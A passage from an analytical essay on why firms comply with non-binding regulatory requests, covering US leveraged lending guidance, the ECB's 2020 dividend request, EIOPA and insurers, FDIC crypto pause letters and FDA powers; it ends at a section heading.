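Asking the whole industry helps only if each firm believes that the others will comply. If Larch thinks its rivals will all stop with probability q, and otherwise all carry on, its expected cost is 40 − 15q, which is below 35 only when q is more than one third. Its rivals face the same problem, so all the firms could comply or all could refuse, depending on what they expect of each other. Real firms have this concern too. A former head of civil enforcement at the EPA told Parrillo that companies negotiating a settlement ask whether the agency will require the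 same of everyone else.

The inequality also shows that a firm can comply with a request that did not change its decision. If B is greater than C, the firm has reason to act without being asked. The request changes its decision only when C is greater than B but less than pS + R + B. For Larch, that range is 10 to 35.

A backstop that only orders the firm to do the same thing later is a weak threat. Suppose the authority could order Larch to stop lending at night but could not fine it for refusing earlier. Larch would then lose 40 and save 10, so S would be 30, and a 20% chance of that is an expected loss of only 6. The right-hand side falls to 21, and Larch does better to refuse and wait. A law that bound every lender would hurt Larch even less, because its rivals would have to stop too. To be effective, a backstop usually has to be worse for the firm than the request, for example because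 it brings a fine, a long investigation or a stricter rule.

Strictly, p should be the amount by which refusing raises the chance of binding action. If Larch expects the authority to act whether or not it complies, the threat gives Larch no reason to comply.

### What the sum leaves out

R and B are hard to observe, so anyone can explain a firm's decision afterwards by choosing suitable values. The inequality can be tested only if someone estimates those values before the firm decides. Professional norms make this harder. An engineer who thinks a product is dangerous may argue for a delay whatever the consequences, and counting her conscience as part of B does not help predict what she will do.

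The inequality also treats the firm as one person. A fine may be trivial for a bank, but an enforcement case can lead the bank to drop a product and can damage the careers of the staff who developed it, so those staff are cautious. A sales manager may lose more from a delay than the company does. The firm's answer can therefore depend on who receives the letter. A small firm may have nobody who understands it. A former deputy head of OSHA told Parrillo that companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees rarely have a full-time safety specialist.

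Firms also act on their beliefs about p, S and R, which can be wrong. Many drug companies fear that a dispute with one part of the FDA will harm their applications in another, and this fear leads them to comply. Several of Parrillo's interviewees thought the fear exaggerated, and one said that the staff who review applications would not even know about such a dispute. Payday lenders and other nonbank financial firms often make the opposite mistake, and some "hope the agency will never find them".

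Regulators can misjudge firms too. The lawyer who described regulatory affairs staff as averse to conflict added that many problems with the FDA's guidance never come up because these staff handle most dealings with the agency. An agency that hears no objections may conclude that its request was sensible and cheap to follow, even though the firms that followed it thought it was neither.

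## Requests to banks and insurers

Banks usually want to stay on good terms with their supervisors. But after three American agencies published guidance on risky corporate loans in 2013, banks made no detectable cut in this lending for about a year and a half. They then cut it sharply, and lenders that the agencies did not supervise took over some of it.

### American guidance on leveraged lending

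Leveraged loans go to companies already deep in debt, often to pay for takeovers. Banks usually make them jointly with other banks and investment funds. In March 2013 the agencies that supervise American banks, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), set out how they expected banks to manage this business. According to *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a post by three New York Fed economists on the blog Liberty Street Economics, leveraged lending reminded the agencies of the mortgage market before the financial crisis because it was growing fast, unregulated investors were joining in, and standards were slipping.

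The agencies asked each bank to define leveraged lending for itself, set limits on it and check that borrowers could repay, but did not ask for a cut of any particular size. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, describes two benchmarks in the guidance. Debts of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries. If a borrower could repay at least half of what it owed within five to seven years, the agencies treated that as evidence that it could manage its debt. A company earning $100 million a year could therefore owe $600 million before supervisors became concerned, and ought to be able to repay $300 million of that within seven years.

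In November 2014 the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions, which explained that the guidance also covered loans a bank bought from others and loans it made only to sell. A bank could no longer assume that selling a loan would protect it from criticism.

Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, measured the response using American supervisors' register of large shared loans. As a stand-in for leveraged loans, they used the share of each lender's new term loans that went to companies rated below investment grade. They then checked whether that share changed after each announcement, using data from late 2009 to September 2015 and allowing for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds.

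The guidance alone did not detectably restrain anyone. The share of risky loans at banks rose in the quarter when it took effect. After the 2014 clarification, the share fell by between 15 and 26 percentage points, depending on how many quarters one counts. It averaged 71% over the whole period. Banks made the cut in loans rated BB or B, while their lending to the riskiest companies, those rated CCC or lower, did not detectably change.

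Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, also found that banks responded only after the agencies clarified their leveraged lending guidance. The same economists' charts in the Liberty Street Economics post two years earlier had suggested an immediate effect. They showed that leveraged lending peaked in the first quarter of 2013, just as the guidance came out, and then declined both in dollars and as a share of corporate lending.

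The two groups of researchers disagree about which banks responded. Kim and colleagues found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, which fits the idea that supervisors' attention makes a request effective. Calem and colleagues found cuts at smaller banks too. They also found larger cuts at foreign banks (27 to 40 points) than at American banks (4 to 16 points, and not always distinguishable from zero), but this gap mostly disappeared among the 125 most active lenders.

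The foreign banks make it hard to credit the guidance with the whole fall. Calem and colleagues treated them as not directly subject to it. If they were a fair comparison group, the guidance would appear to have had no effect on American banks' risky lending, or even to have increased it. Calem and colleagues suggest that Europe's sovereign debt crisis may have made foreign banks more cautious, which would weaken the case that the guidance caused the fall. The guidance may also have reached foreign banks indirectly, since they often join loans that American banks arrange. In that case, its effect extended beyond the agencies' formal reach.

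The findings may differ partly because the studies measured lending differently. The New York Fed economists' 2016 analysis counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above a standard benchmark, and totaled the dollar value of those loans. Calem and colleagues used credit ratings and shares of each lender's own business. A general fall in rates for risky borrowers would push some loans below the interest-rate threshold and look like a cut in lending. But nonbank lenders increased their leveraged lending by the same measure, so a general fall in rates cannot explain the decline at banks.

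### Why the banks waited

Calem and colleagues list several reasons guidance can fail: banks may already be doing what it describes, examiners may not follow up, or it may arrive after banks have taken the risks. The first and last reasons do not fit the leveraged lending case, since banks had lending to cut and later cut it.

That leaves two main explanations, clearer guidance and closer scrutiny. The 2014 answers may have closed loopholes that banks had been using. Calem and colleagues also suggest that the answers came at the end of a long exchange between banks and their supervisors, during which examiners may have found weaknesses in how banks managed these loans. The two changes happened at the same time, so researchers cannot separate their effects using the lending data. A regulator that published clarifications without checking whether firms followed them might get a much smaller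 response.

A third possibility is that banks were reacting to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a severe downturn. The 2015 test included a sharp deterioration in corporate credit that mostly affected heavily indebted companies, so tested banks had a separate reason to hold fewer loans to them. But banks that did not take the test also cut back after the clarification, so the test cannot be the whole explanation.

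The stress tests are a useful comparison because they have legal force. If a bank does badly, the Federal Reserve can object to its plans to pay dividends. After the 2011 test, the tested banks' share of new large mortgages fell by almost 3.4 percentage points in the average state, and banks with less capital lost more. The 2012 test assumed a much worse fall in house prices (21% rather than 11%), yet neither it nor the later tests had a consistent effect on this lending. Calem and colleagues think this is probably because banks had built up more capital by then.

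An earlier piece of American guidance also seems to have worked. In 2006 supervisors tried to limit how heavily banks concentrated on commercial property loans. Bassett and Marsh, whose 2015 study Calem and colleagues cite, found that the guidance significantly affected the growth of such lending at the banks it touched most. But property markets fell soon afterwards, and the banks with the most property loans had the most reason to cut back, whatever their supervisors said. A comparison that doesn't fully account for this will overstate the guidance's effect.

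### Where the loans went

Kim and colleagues found that the 2013 guidance caused leveraged lending to move from banks to nonbanks, such as private equity firms. These nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans. If so, some of the risk returned to the banks indirectly. A bank that lends to a fund is usually better protected than one that lends directly to an indebted company, because the fund's owners lose their money first. But the bank can still lose money if enough of the fund's borrowers fail together, and the underlying loans may be harder for its supervisor to see.

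The migration would have been worse for the financial system if nonbanks had also lent more recklessly than banks, but Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies. In the earlier example of night loans, a displaced loan probably did about as much harm as the original one, and perhaps less to depositors.

Calem and colleagues found little change at nonbanks, but this is weak evidence against displacement because they measured the risky share of each lender's own loans, which was already above 90% at nonbanks. If a fund that makes $10 billion of new loans a year, $9.5 billion of them risky, doubled both amounts, its risky share would stay at 95% despite the extra $9.5 billion of risky loans. The supervisors' register also leaves out loans that nonbanks arranged themselves, where displaced lending would be hardest to trace.

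It is harder to say how much of the nonbanks' growth the guidance caused. Some of it would have happened anyway, because unregulated investors were already moving into the market before 2013. Their arrival was one reason the agencies acted.

### A request that Congress should have seen

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which can cover guidance that does not bind banks. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and it gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning the rule. The three agencies had not sent the guidance. They argued that it set no legally binding standard and only explained how they would use their discretion.

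GAO agreed that the guidance was a non-binding statement of policy but decided that it was still a rule. The Act adopts a broad definition of a rule, which covers any general statement by an agency that will apply in future and sets out law or policy. The Act's sponsors had also said that it covered policy statements. The agencies therefore could not lawfully put the guidance into effect without first telling Congress, even though banks had no legal duty to follow it.

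On 5 December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the guidance and the 2014 answers, but the Federal Reserve did not join them. In the joint announcement, the OCC (2025) and the FDIC called the guidance "overly restrictive" and said it had mistakenly covered some loans to financially sound companies. They also blamed it for a significant drop in regulated banks' share of leveraged lending and significant growth in the nonbanks' share. They acknowledged that nobody had ever submitted it to Congress.

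The two agencies attributed a large effect to a document that banks could legally ignore. Their account of where the loans went agrees with Kim and colleagues'. But the agencies were justifying a repeal, and their announcement gave no estimate of how much the guidance had contributed to twelve years of nonbank growth. Calem and colleagues' data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether banks relaxed after GAO's decision.

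Banks still have to satisfy examiners about leveraged loans. The OCC and the FDIC replaced the old guidance with eight general principles, under which each bank chooses its own definition of a leveraged loan and keeps its lending within its stated appetite for risk. The agencies also promised to seek public comment before issuing any further guidance, which gives up much of the speed that makes guidance attractive to a regulator.

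### The ECB's request to withhold dividends

At the start of the pandemic, on 27 March 2020, the European Central Bank (ECB) issued a non-binding recommendation that the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises directly, pay no dividends until at least 1 October. It wanted them to keep the money to absorb losses and continue lending. In July it extended the request to January 2021.

Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza (2023), in *Supervisory policy stimulus*, used confidential ECB survey data on the dividends that 110 banks had planned before the recommendation and those they had cancelled. Fifty-three banks withheld their entire dividend. Most of the other 57 had nothing left to withhold, so they should not be counted as refusing.

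| Banks counted | How many withheld everything |
|---|---|
| All banks in the survey | 53 of 110 (48%) |
| Banks that had planned a dividend for 2020 | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| Banks that still had a dividend and were free to cancel it | All of them |

Thirty-five of the 110 banks had planned no dividend. The remaining 22 paid some or all of what they had planned, mostly before the ECB asked. Dautović and colleagues identify only five banks that paid anything afterwards, and all five were legally committed to pay because shareholders had already approved the payment.

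Banks had a slight incentive to exaggerate their earlier dividend plans in the surveys, because they were reporting to the same supervisors that had just asked them to drop those plans. But boards had settled most of the plans in late 2019 or early 2020, before anyone expected the request, and a large bank would struggle to invent a planned dividend undetected.

The pandemic gave banks good reason to save money, and some would surely have reduced their payouts without being asked, but it is unlikely that all 53 would have cancelled them entirely. In past crises, banks have tended to maintain or even increase their dividends to show investors that they were strong, according to several studies that Dautović and colleagues cite. If a bank cuts its dividend alone, investors may suspect that it is in trouble. When a supervisor asks every large bank to cut at once, a cut reveals much less about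 any one of them, so each bank has less to lose by complying.

The evidence does not show why they all agreed. The ECB examines these banks continuously, and in March 2020 a bank that paid its shareholders while governments were rescuing its customers would have looked bad. The request was also temporary, so banks could hope to pay shareholders later. Any of these reasons might have been enough for some banks.

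### What the withheld dividends did for lending

Banks kept €11.8 billion of their 2019 profits that they had planned to pay out. Regulators require a bank to hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Retained profit adds to capital, so a bank can lend several euros for each euro it keeps. Dautović and colleagues calculate that the €11.8 billion could have supported up to €141 billion of new assets, or about €12 for every euro withheld. Banks could also have kept the money as a cushion against losses.

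Dautović and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from more than one bank. They compared how fast each company's loans grew at banks that withheld large dividends and at banks that withheld none. Because the borrower was the same, its own need for money could not explain a difference. They also allowed for government loan guarantees, pauses in loan repayments and cheap central bank funding, all of which boosted lending in the same months.

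Each percentage point of withheld dividends, measured against risk-weighted assets, went with about 4.4 points of extra loan growth. A full point is a very large dividend by the standards of these banks. The average among banks that withheld was 0.47 points, so the estimated effect is

4.4 × 0.47 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

(The short summary in *A new tool in the box* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) gives 2.2.) This figure applies to banks that withheld dividends. Across all banks, including those with nothing to withhold, the average was 0.24 points for the rest of 2020, and the same calculation gives 4.4 × 0.24, or about 1.1 points. Lending grew by an average of 18.1% in the quarter after the pandemic began, so the request accounted for a small part of that growth.

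The estimate also depends on which loans one counts.

| Loans compared | Extra growth per point withheld | At the average of 0.47 points |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than one bank | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| All companies, including those with a single bank | 2.7 to 2.9 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Loans without a government guarantee | 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The second row is lower because Dautović and colleagues found no significant effect on companies with a single bank, most of which are very small. The third row suggests that government guarantees and withheld dividends reinforced each other, since a bank with spare capital was more willing to lend when the state bore part of the risk. Part of the 2.1 points therefore depended on a policy the ECB did not control.

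The comparison could also exaggerate the effect. If a company moved its borrowing from a bank with little spare capital to one that had just cancelled a dividend, the second bank's lending would grow faster even though the company had borrowed nothing extra. Lending by the two groups of banks had also not moved exactly in parallel before the request, although it had risen and fallen in the same quarters. Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, which gave them access to data outsiders could not use but also meant they were judging their employer's policy. Their estimate is at least smaller than an earlier Spanish one by Martínez-Miera and Vegas, who found about three times the effect per point but did not allow for the other support measures.

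Most of the extra lending came in the third quarter of 2020, and the effect had disappeared by the fourth. Dautović and colleagues suggest that banks at first held on to the money because they hoped to pay it out in October, then lent it once the ECB extended the request in July and it was clear the capital would stay in the bank for the rest of the year. Instructions from head office may also have taken time to reach the branches. If the first explanation is right, a short pause with an uncertain end can get full compliance and still delay the benefit the regulator wanted.

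The effect on lending was indistinguishable from zero among the quarter of banks closest to their minimum capital requirements. These banks probably used the money to strengthen their own finances, which the ECB had also wanted. Lending rose more for small and medium-sized companies and for the industries that lockdowns hit hardest. Lending to the weakest borrowers did not rise significantly; a rise would have suggested that banks were using the money to hide old losses.

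### The same request to insurers

Six days after the ECB's request to banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) urged insurers to suspend dividends and share buybacks. The two requests were very similar, but the ECB supervises large banks directly, while EIOPA coordinates national regulators and cannot force an insurer to follow such a request. Many of those regulators also lacked the power to ban dividends outright, and several made milder requests of their own.

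The response among 33 listed European insurers and reinsurers varied by country.

| Country | The national regulator's position | What insurers in the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A blanket ban was unnecessary, and each insurer should consider its own situation | All paid |
| Italy | Insurers should use extreme caution | Paid |
| Switzerland (outside EIOPA) | Welcomed the suspension of share buybacks | Paid dividends |
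| United Kingdom (outside EIOPA) | Boards should pay close attention to protecting policyholders | Three of six paid |
| Norway | Boards should review payouts in light of the crisis | One of two paid |
| France and Spain | Strong support for EIOPA's request | One insurer in each country paid |

Insurers mostly acted in line with their own national regulator's position. The German companies went against EIOPA's wishes, but BaFin, the German regulator, had publicly said that a general halt to dividends was unnecessary. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asked insurers to consider policyholders but did not ask them to cancel dividends, and three of the six British companies paid them. Those three could reasonably say that they had complied with the request.

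Some insurers may have paid dividends before EIOPA asked them not to, so the number that paid doesn't show how many refused. Among the ECB's 110 banks, 22 (20%) paid some dividends in 2020, but none of the banks that could still cancel their dividends refused the ECB's request.

Insurers may have been less willing to comply for reasons unrelated to EIOPA's lack of power. For example, they might have felt financially stronger than banks, although the pandemic hurt them too. Their investments lost value, and lower interest rates raised the present cost of the future payments they had promised. The condition of insurers as a whole also does little to explain the differences between countries, because French and German companies faced the same markets. If German insurers were in better shape than French ones, that may explain both why they saw no need for a halt and why BaFin declined to support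 one. BaFin's position would then partly reflect the insurers' finances rather than explain their decisions.

The purpose of the request may have mattered more. A bank that keeps its profits can lend them to struggling businesses, and governments badly wanted banks to lend in the spring of 2020. An insurer that keeps its profits mainly protects its policyholders against losses that may never come. Its board could more easily conclude, and tell shareholders, that the company did not need the money.

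The request does not seem to have alarmed investors for long. On the day after EIOPA's statement, the 33 insurers' shares fell on average 3.2% more than expected from the general market, but they regained almost exactly as much over the next two trading days. However, April 2020 was unusually turbulent, and the shares may have recovered partly because investors realised that many insurers would pay anyway.

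Timing is a weaker explanation for the gap between the sectors. A company may be legally unable to cancel a dividend its shareholders have already approved, as five of the banks found. But insurers heard from EIOPA only six days after banks heard from the ECB, so timing could explain a large difference only if many insurers had held their annual meetings that week or unusually early in the year. Anyone with the meeting dates could check this by excluding insurers whose shareholders voted before 2 April and counting how many of the rest still paid.

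## Requests to stay out of crypto

Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC asked 24 American banks to hold back from cryptocurrency. It gave no end date, unlike the ECB when it asked banks to withhold dividends. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, so these banks had good reason to comply. Most dropped their plans, but crypto prices collapsed in the same period, and many might have lost interest anyway.

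### What the FDIC asked for

Most of the banks wanted to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin in the bank's own app, while an outside company handled the trades. The FDIC planned in 2021 to publish guidance on what it would allow, but in 2022 it decided to study individual banks' plans first. On 7 April 2022 it asked every bank it supervised to report any current or planned crypto activity, and promised feedback "in a timely manner". By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were involved in crypto or interested in it, according to *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the agency's inspector general.

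The FDIC sent its first "pause letter" on 11 March 2022, almost four weeks before that general request. In a letter quoted by Banking Dive, it told one bank, "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity," and said it would later tell all its banks what it expected of them.

Most of the letters asked for less than that. LexBlog published a law firm's count of all 25 letters. They went to 24 banks, one of which received two.

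| What the FDIC asked the bank to do | Letters |
|---|---|
| Not expand the service | 9 |
| Pause the service, or not start it | 7 |
| Send more information before starting | 6 |
| Pause all crypto activity | 2 |
| Report later changes, with no pause | 1 |

By this count, nine letters asked for a complete stop, either to one service or to all crypto activity. The same article describes three requests to halt all crypto activity, two from the FDIC's Dallas office and one from New York. The categories overlap, though. A request for information before launch can also work as a pause if the agency takes months to read the answers.

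Some of the activities were very small. *Testimony of Paul Grewal* (Grewal, 2025) quotes an October 2022 letter to a bank that had swapped less than $25,000 of crypto for NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of something, such as a picture). The FDIC asked the bank to buy no more until a review was complete. The same bank seems to appear in FinReg Foundry's *Document Directory*, which summarises records the FDIC later released. The bank told the FDIC that the holdings were immaterial and for marketing. The FDIC asked for either a legal analysis and a risk assessment or a plan to sell. The bank sold, and the FDIC closed its review in June 2024, twenty months after the letter.

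The directory is the easiest way to navigate nearly 1,000 pages of poor scans, but its account of any one bank could be wrong in places. AI wrote the summaries, and experts have checked only some of them. One summary lists a bank's total Bitcoin trades as $92,000 but a single customer's purchases as "$50M", which presumably means $50,000, since bankers often write M for thousand.

### A pause with no end

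One letter the FDIC released shows how long a bank could wait. The bank first presented its Bitcoin plan to the agency in May 2021. On 21 October 2022, after several more exchanges and with an examination under way, the FDIC asked it to "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the review was complete, but the letter gave no completion date.

The inspector general found that the FDIC had not set an expected time for these reviews or defined when one was complete. When one bank asked for approval, the FDIC replied that its procedure did not provide for a "non-objection", the usual term for a supervisor's go-ahead. The FDIC still asked the bank not to proceed until the bank had received feedback. The bank therefore had to wait for a response that might not tell it whether it could start.

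By August 2023 the FDIC had given feedback to only some of the banks. Its managers said the others had given up, changed their plans, proposed something complicated, or not sent the information the FDIC wanted. These reasons may explain the later delays, but FinReg Foundry's summaries of three cases in the Dallas region show that the FDIC was slow to send detailed questions.

| FDIC asks the bank to hold off | FDIC sends its detailed questions | What the bank did |
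|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2022 | 26 September 2022 | Dropped the plan on 12 December 2022 |
| April 2022 | August 2022 | Ended its agreement with its partner by early January 2023 |
| 4 May 2022 | 8 September 2022 | Reported on 21 October 2022 that it had shelved the plan indefinitely |

In *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto*, the anonymous blogger behind bankregblog admits to a bias against crypto and finds it easy to believe that banks had been doing "some pretty silly stuff", but still doubts that "ghosting" them was the best way for the FDIC to make the point.

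The FDIC agreed that by 30 January 2024 it would set timeframes and define when a review ends. A year later, according to Grewal, the inspector general still listed the recommendation as unimplemented. The FDIC had told its regional offices to set timeframes but had set none itself.

### Why the banks gave up

The FDIC's old and new leaders agreed that most banks with pause letters had stopped actively pursuing crypto, but disagreed about why. In September 2023 the agency's head of bank supervision wrote that the banks had apparently stopped because market conditions had changed. Travis Hill, who became acting chairman in January 2025, blamed the agency. In a statement that the FDIC (2025) published with the records, he said that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying" because the agency had repeatedly demanded information, gone months without responding, and directed banks to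 pause.

Both FDIC officials had a case to make. The supervision head was answering criticism of her own division. Hill had criticized the policy in March 2024, saying the FDIC seemed "closed for business" to banks interested in blockchain, and he was now replacing it. He also seems to have been describing all the banks in the released records, including many that never received a pause letter.

The market explanation is plausible. Bitcoin fell from over $47,000 to less than $17,000 during 2022. TerraUSD, a stablecoin meant to hold its value at one dollar, collapsed in May. The lenders Celsius and Voyager went bankrupt in July, and the exchange FTX followed in November. That month, a bank in the Kansas City region told the FDIC that it might abandon its planned service because of FTX. The FDIC had not yet sent the bank its questions, and an FDIC representative said the agency took no position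 on the plan. A bank in the Chicago region also gave FTX as its reason for quitting.

Other banks gave mixed reasons. One chief executive in the San Francisco region cited market volatility and "regulatory risk", and a bank in the New York region cited volatility and changing regulation. All of them were explaining themselves to their own supervisor and had reason to blame the market rather than the FDIC, so their explanations probably understate the effect of the FDIC's resistance.

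The two causes also worked together. The FDIC sent its first letters before TerraUSD collapsed, when banks were still keen, and the market had fallen by the time it followed up with detailed questions. A bank that had received a quick yes in April 2022 might have launched a crypto service that summer and closed it within a year or so. For such a bank, the request prevented a short-lived service, a smaller effect than keeping the bank out of crypto for good.

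A researcher could compare the 24 banks that received pause letters with the other 70 or so that had reported an interest in crypto. This would compare more pressure with less, because the FDIC also sent many of the others lists of two dozen or more questions. The 24 were probably also closer to launching, and may have been keener to continue.

### Banks that carried on

The FDIC asked some banks only not to expand their crypto services, so they could comply and still serve existing customers. One bank in the Dallas region had started a Bitcoin service in February 2022. It agreed not to expand the service and kept it running until its technology provider ended the contract. Providers also ended agreements with banks in the Atlanta and San Francisco regions in 2023. The FDIC's requests may have contributed to these withdrawals, since a provider earns little from a bank that cannot add customers,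 but market conditions were also bad for providers.

Some banks negotiated with the FDIC. In January 2023 the agency told a bank in the New York region that it could not conclude that a product on a public blockchain was safe, partly because the bank would rely on computers whose operators had no contract with it. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, and anyone can help run a public one. Later that year a bank in the Dallas region proposed moving its own project to a private blockchain with central control and no token. Another bank argued back in March 2024, sending the FDIC a letter that quoted Hill, then the agency's vice chairman, on the difference between cryptocurrency and using a blockchain to keep records. The bank also asked for a meeting.

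At least one bank told the FDIC's Kansas City office that it intended to offer crypto through a partner, then began letting customers trade Bitcoin and Ethereum in its app. Examiners cited it for advertisements that did not make clear that the FDIC did not insure these products, and planned to check at the next examination whether it had fixed them. The directory's summary mentions no request to pause, so the bank was not clearly defying one. None of the summaries clearly describes a bank refusing such a request, which fits Parrillo's evidence that banks avoid antagonising their examiners.

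### Safety or exclusion

The FDIC had reason to be concerned. It did not know which banks were involved in crypto, or how deeply. One crypto company that went bankrupt in 2022 had falsely told customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money. A customer who saw Bitcoin beside an insured savings account in a bank's app could easily assume that the Bitcoin was insured too, even if nobody said so. Banks that took deposits from crypto companies also risked sudden withdrawals. If a bank holds the dollars behind a stablecoin and the coin's owners rush to cash in, the bank has to pay out that money at once.

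Examiners found problems at banks that had already launched crypto services. According to FinReg Foundry, one bank in the Dallas region had no formal policies for its Bitcoin service and had not assessed the risks specific to crypto. It also used the FDIC's official advertising statement to promote a product the FDIC did not insure.

The FDIC could reasonably ask for a pause while it investigated these risks, but its investigation made little progress. In October 2023, nineteen months after the first letter, the FDIC's inspector general reported that the agency had identified many risks but had not assessed how likely or serious they were.

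On 6 February 2025, Paul Grewal, the chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, told a House subcommittee that the FDIC's letters were part of a secret campaign to cut a legal industry off from banks. The industry calls this alleged campaign Operation Choke Point 2.0. Banking Dive describes the original Operation Choke Point as an Obama-era effort that cut off businesses such as payday lenders, gambling companies and gun sellers from banking.

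Grewal's best evidence is that the FDIC's private requests contradicted its public statements. In January 2023, the FDIC and two other agencies announced that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer, but the FDIC was still privately asking banks to stay out of crypto.

The FDIC's defenders can answer that selling Bitcoin to customers is different from providing a bank account to a crypto company. Banking Dive found that the letters told banks to pause their own crypto activities but did not expressly order them to stop serving crypto firms. Other records support this distinction. In 2022 examiners asked one bank to look harder at large cash deposits into Bitcoin machines, but said they were not asking it to drop its crypto customers. In late 2023 a bank in the San Francisco region told the FDIC that it had opened an account for a crypto exchange's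 own business funds.

However, the FDIC did not always keep to that distinction. In May 2023 a bank told the agency that it planned to hold a stablecoin issuer's dollar reserves. Although this was a deposit account for a crypto customer, the FDIC told the bank not to proceed with any crypto activity. The agency also sent long lists of questions to banks that wanted to open accounts for exchanges. The records do not prove that the FDIC meant to exclude the industry, but its process gave cautious banks a reason to turn such customers away.

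Some of Grewal's other points are weaker. He thinks the FDIC wrote to banks' boards of directors to intimidate them, but it also addresses ordinary examination reports to boards. He told Congress that the inspector general had criticised the FDIC for limiting innovation, but the inspector general had only warned that it might do so inadvertently. Coinbase also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Three days before Grewal testified, it asked regulators to let banks outsource crypto trading and storage to companies like itself.

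The FDIC's requests probably did little to stop people buying Bitcoin, because they could still use an exchange. One bank in the Kansas City region had found that its customers were already making digital currency transactions. As with leveraged loans, the activity could continue outside the banks. This would suit a regulator trying to protect banks, but it would not help customers who lost money when an exchange failed.

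Some crypto companies found other banks too. After a bank in the San Francisco region turned one away in November 2023, the bank's chief executive told the FDIC that the company had found another bank. A different bank closed a crypto company's accounts and transferred the money to another institution. These cases don't show how easy it was to switch, because a company that found no other bank would be unlikely to appear in the records of the bank that rejected it.

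### How the letters became public

Until late 2024, outsiders knew about the letters mainly from the inspector general's report, in which the FDIC had blacked out the number of banks. Coinbase hired a consultancy, History Associates, which requested copies of the letters in November 2023. The FDIC refused to release any, and the consultancy sued in June 2024.

On 6 December the FDIC released 23 heavily redacted letters, as the law firm Orrick (2024) reported. The judge complained that the agency could not "simply blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". In January 2025 the FDIC released less redacted copies and two more letters. The judge then ordered it to search for more letters, and on 5 February, two days before the deadline, Hill released 175 documents. According to the FDIC's index, 64 concern the 24 banks with pause letters and 111 concern other institutions.

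On 28 March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its 2022 request that banks notify it of crypto activities, and told them they could engage in legally permissible ones without its prior approval. In April the FDIC and the Federal Reserve withdrew two joint statements from 2023 on the risks of crypto.

This reversal allows a test of the two explanations. Many of the 24 banks should have revived their plans soon afterwards if the FDIC had been the main obstacle, but few would have if the banks had lost interest. The test is imperfect because Bitcoin's price had recovered by then and the new administration favoured crypto, and either change might have led a bank to return.

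### Who needed the FDIC

The banks needed the FDIC's goodwill because it examined them. A few of the banks that received pause letters left its supervision, for reasons that are not in the public record. A bank that switched regulators to escape the requests would have gained little, because the Federal Reserve and the OCC had also asked their banks to report crypto activities.

Many banks also gave up little by staying out of crypto. The Kansas City bank that hesitated after FTX had told the FDIC that its service was meant to keep it competitive rather than bring in much revenue. In the earlier inequality, the cost of complying (C) was low and the value of the regulator's goodwill (R) was high. The secrecy of the letters may have made compliance slightly harder, because a bank worried about its competitors could not know which of them the FDIC had also asked to wait.

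Crypto companies did not need the FDIC's permission to operate. To stop them from claiming that their products were FDIC-insured, the agency relied on a law against such claims and sent a dozen public letters in about a year. Coinbase had other regulators but was not an FDIC-supervised bank, so it could sue the agency with less risk than a supervised bank would face.

But crypto companies needed bank accounts. Grewal said Coinbase had managed because it was a public company with strong banking partners, while many smaller companies had been less fortunate. He gave no figures, and Coinbase was campaigning against the policy, but the mechanism is plausible. A regulator can put pressure on a firm it does not supervise by making requests to the firm's suppliers, but only if the suppliers need the regulator's goodwill and the firm cannot easily replace them.

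## Requests to drug and supplement makers

Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so they depend on their regulator at least as much as banks do. Dietary supplement makers don't need approval to sell their products. The FDA asks both to stop selling some products. Drug companies usually agree, but researchers have found illegal stimulants in supplements about six years after the FDA warned the companies that sold them.

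### What the FDA can order

The FDA's powers depend on the product and on what the agency wants.

| What the FDA wants | Can it give an order? | What it usually does |
|---|---|---|
| A company to stop a clinical trial | Yes, at once | Orders it |
| A new safety warning on a drug's label | Yes, after a short exchange with the company | Negotiates the wording |
| An approved drug off the market | Yes, after giving notice and the chance of a hearing | Asks first |
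| A recall of a drug already in pharmacies | Only for some products, such as opioids and hazardous biologics (vaccines and gene therapies, for example) | Asks |
| A recall of a dietary supplement | Yes, since 2011, if the product is likely to cause serious harm | Asks or sends a warning letter |
| The results of a finished trial | The law already requires many companies to post them, and the FDA can fine those that do not | Writes to the company first |

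Forcing an approved drug off the market can take months or years. According to AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*, the FDA therefore usually makes an informal request, and companies "almost always comply". In the rare cases where a company has refused, the FDA has won after hearings and appeals. A company that refuses will probably lose, but it can keep selling the drug until then.

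Refusal is riskier for a company that has another drug under review, or a trial that the FDA could halt.

### Elevidys in July 2025

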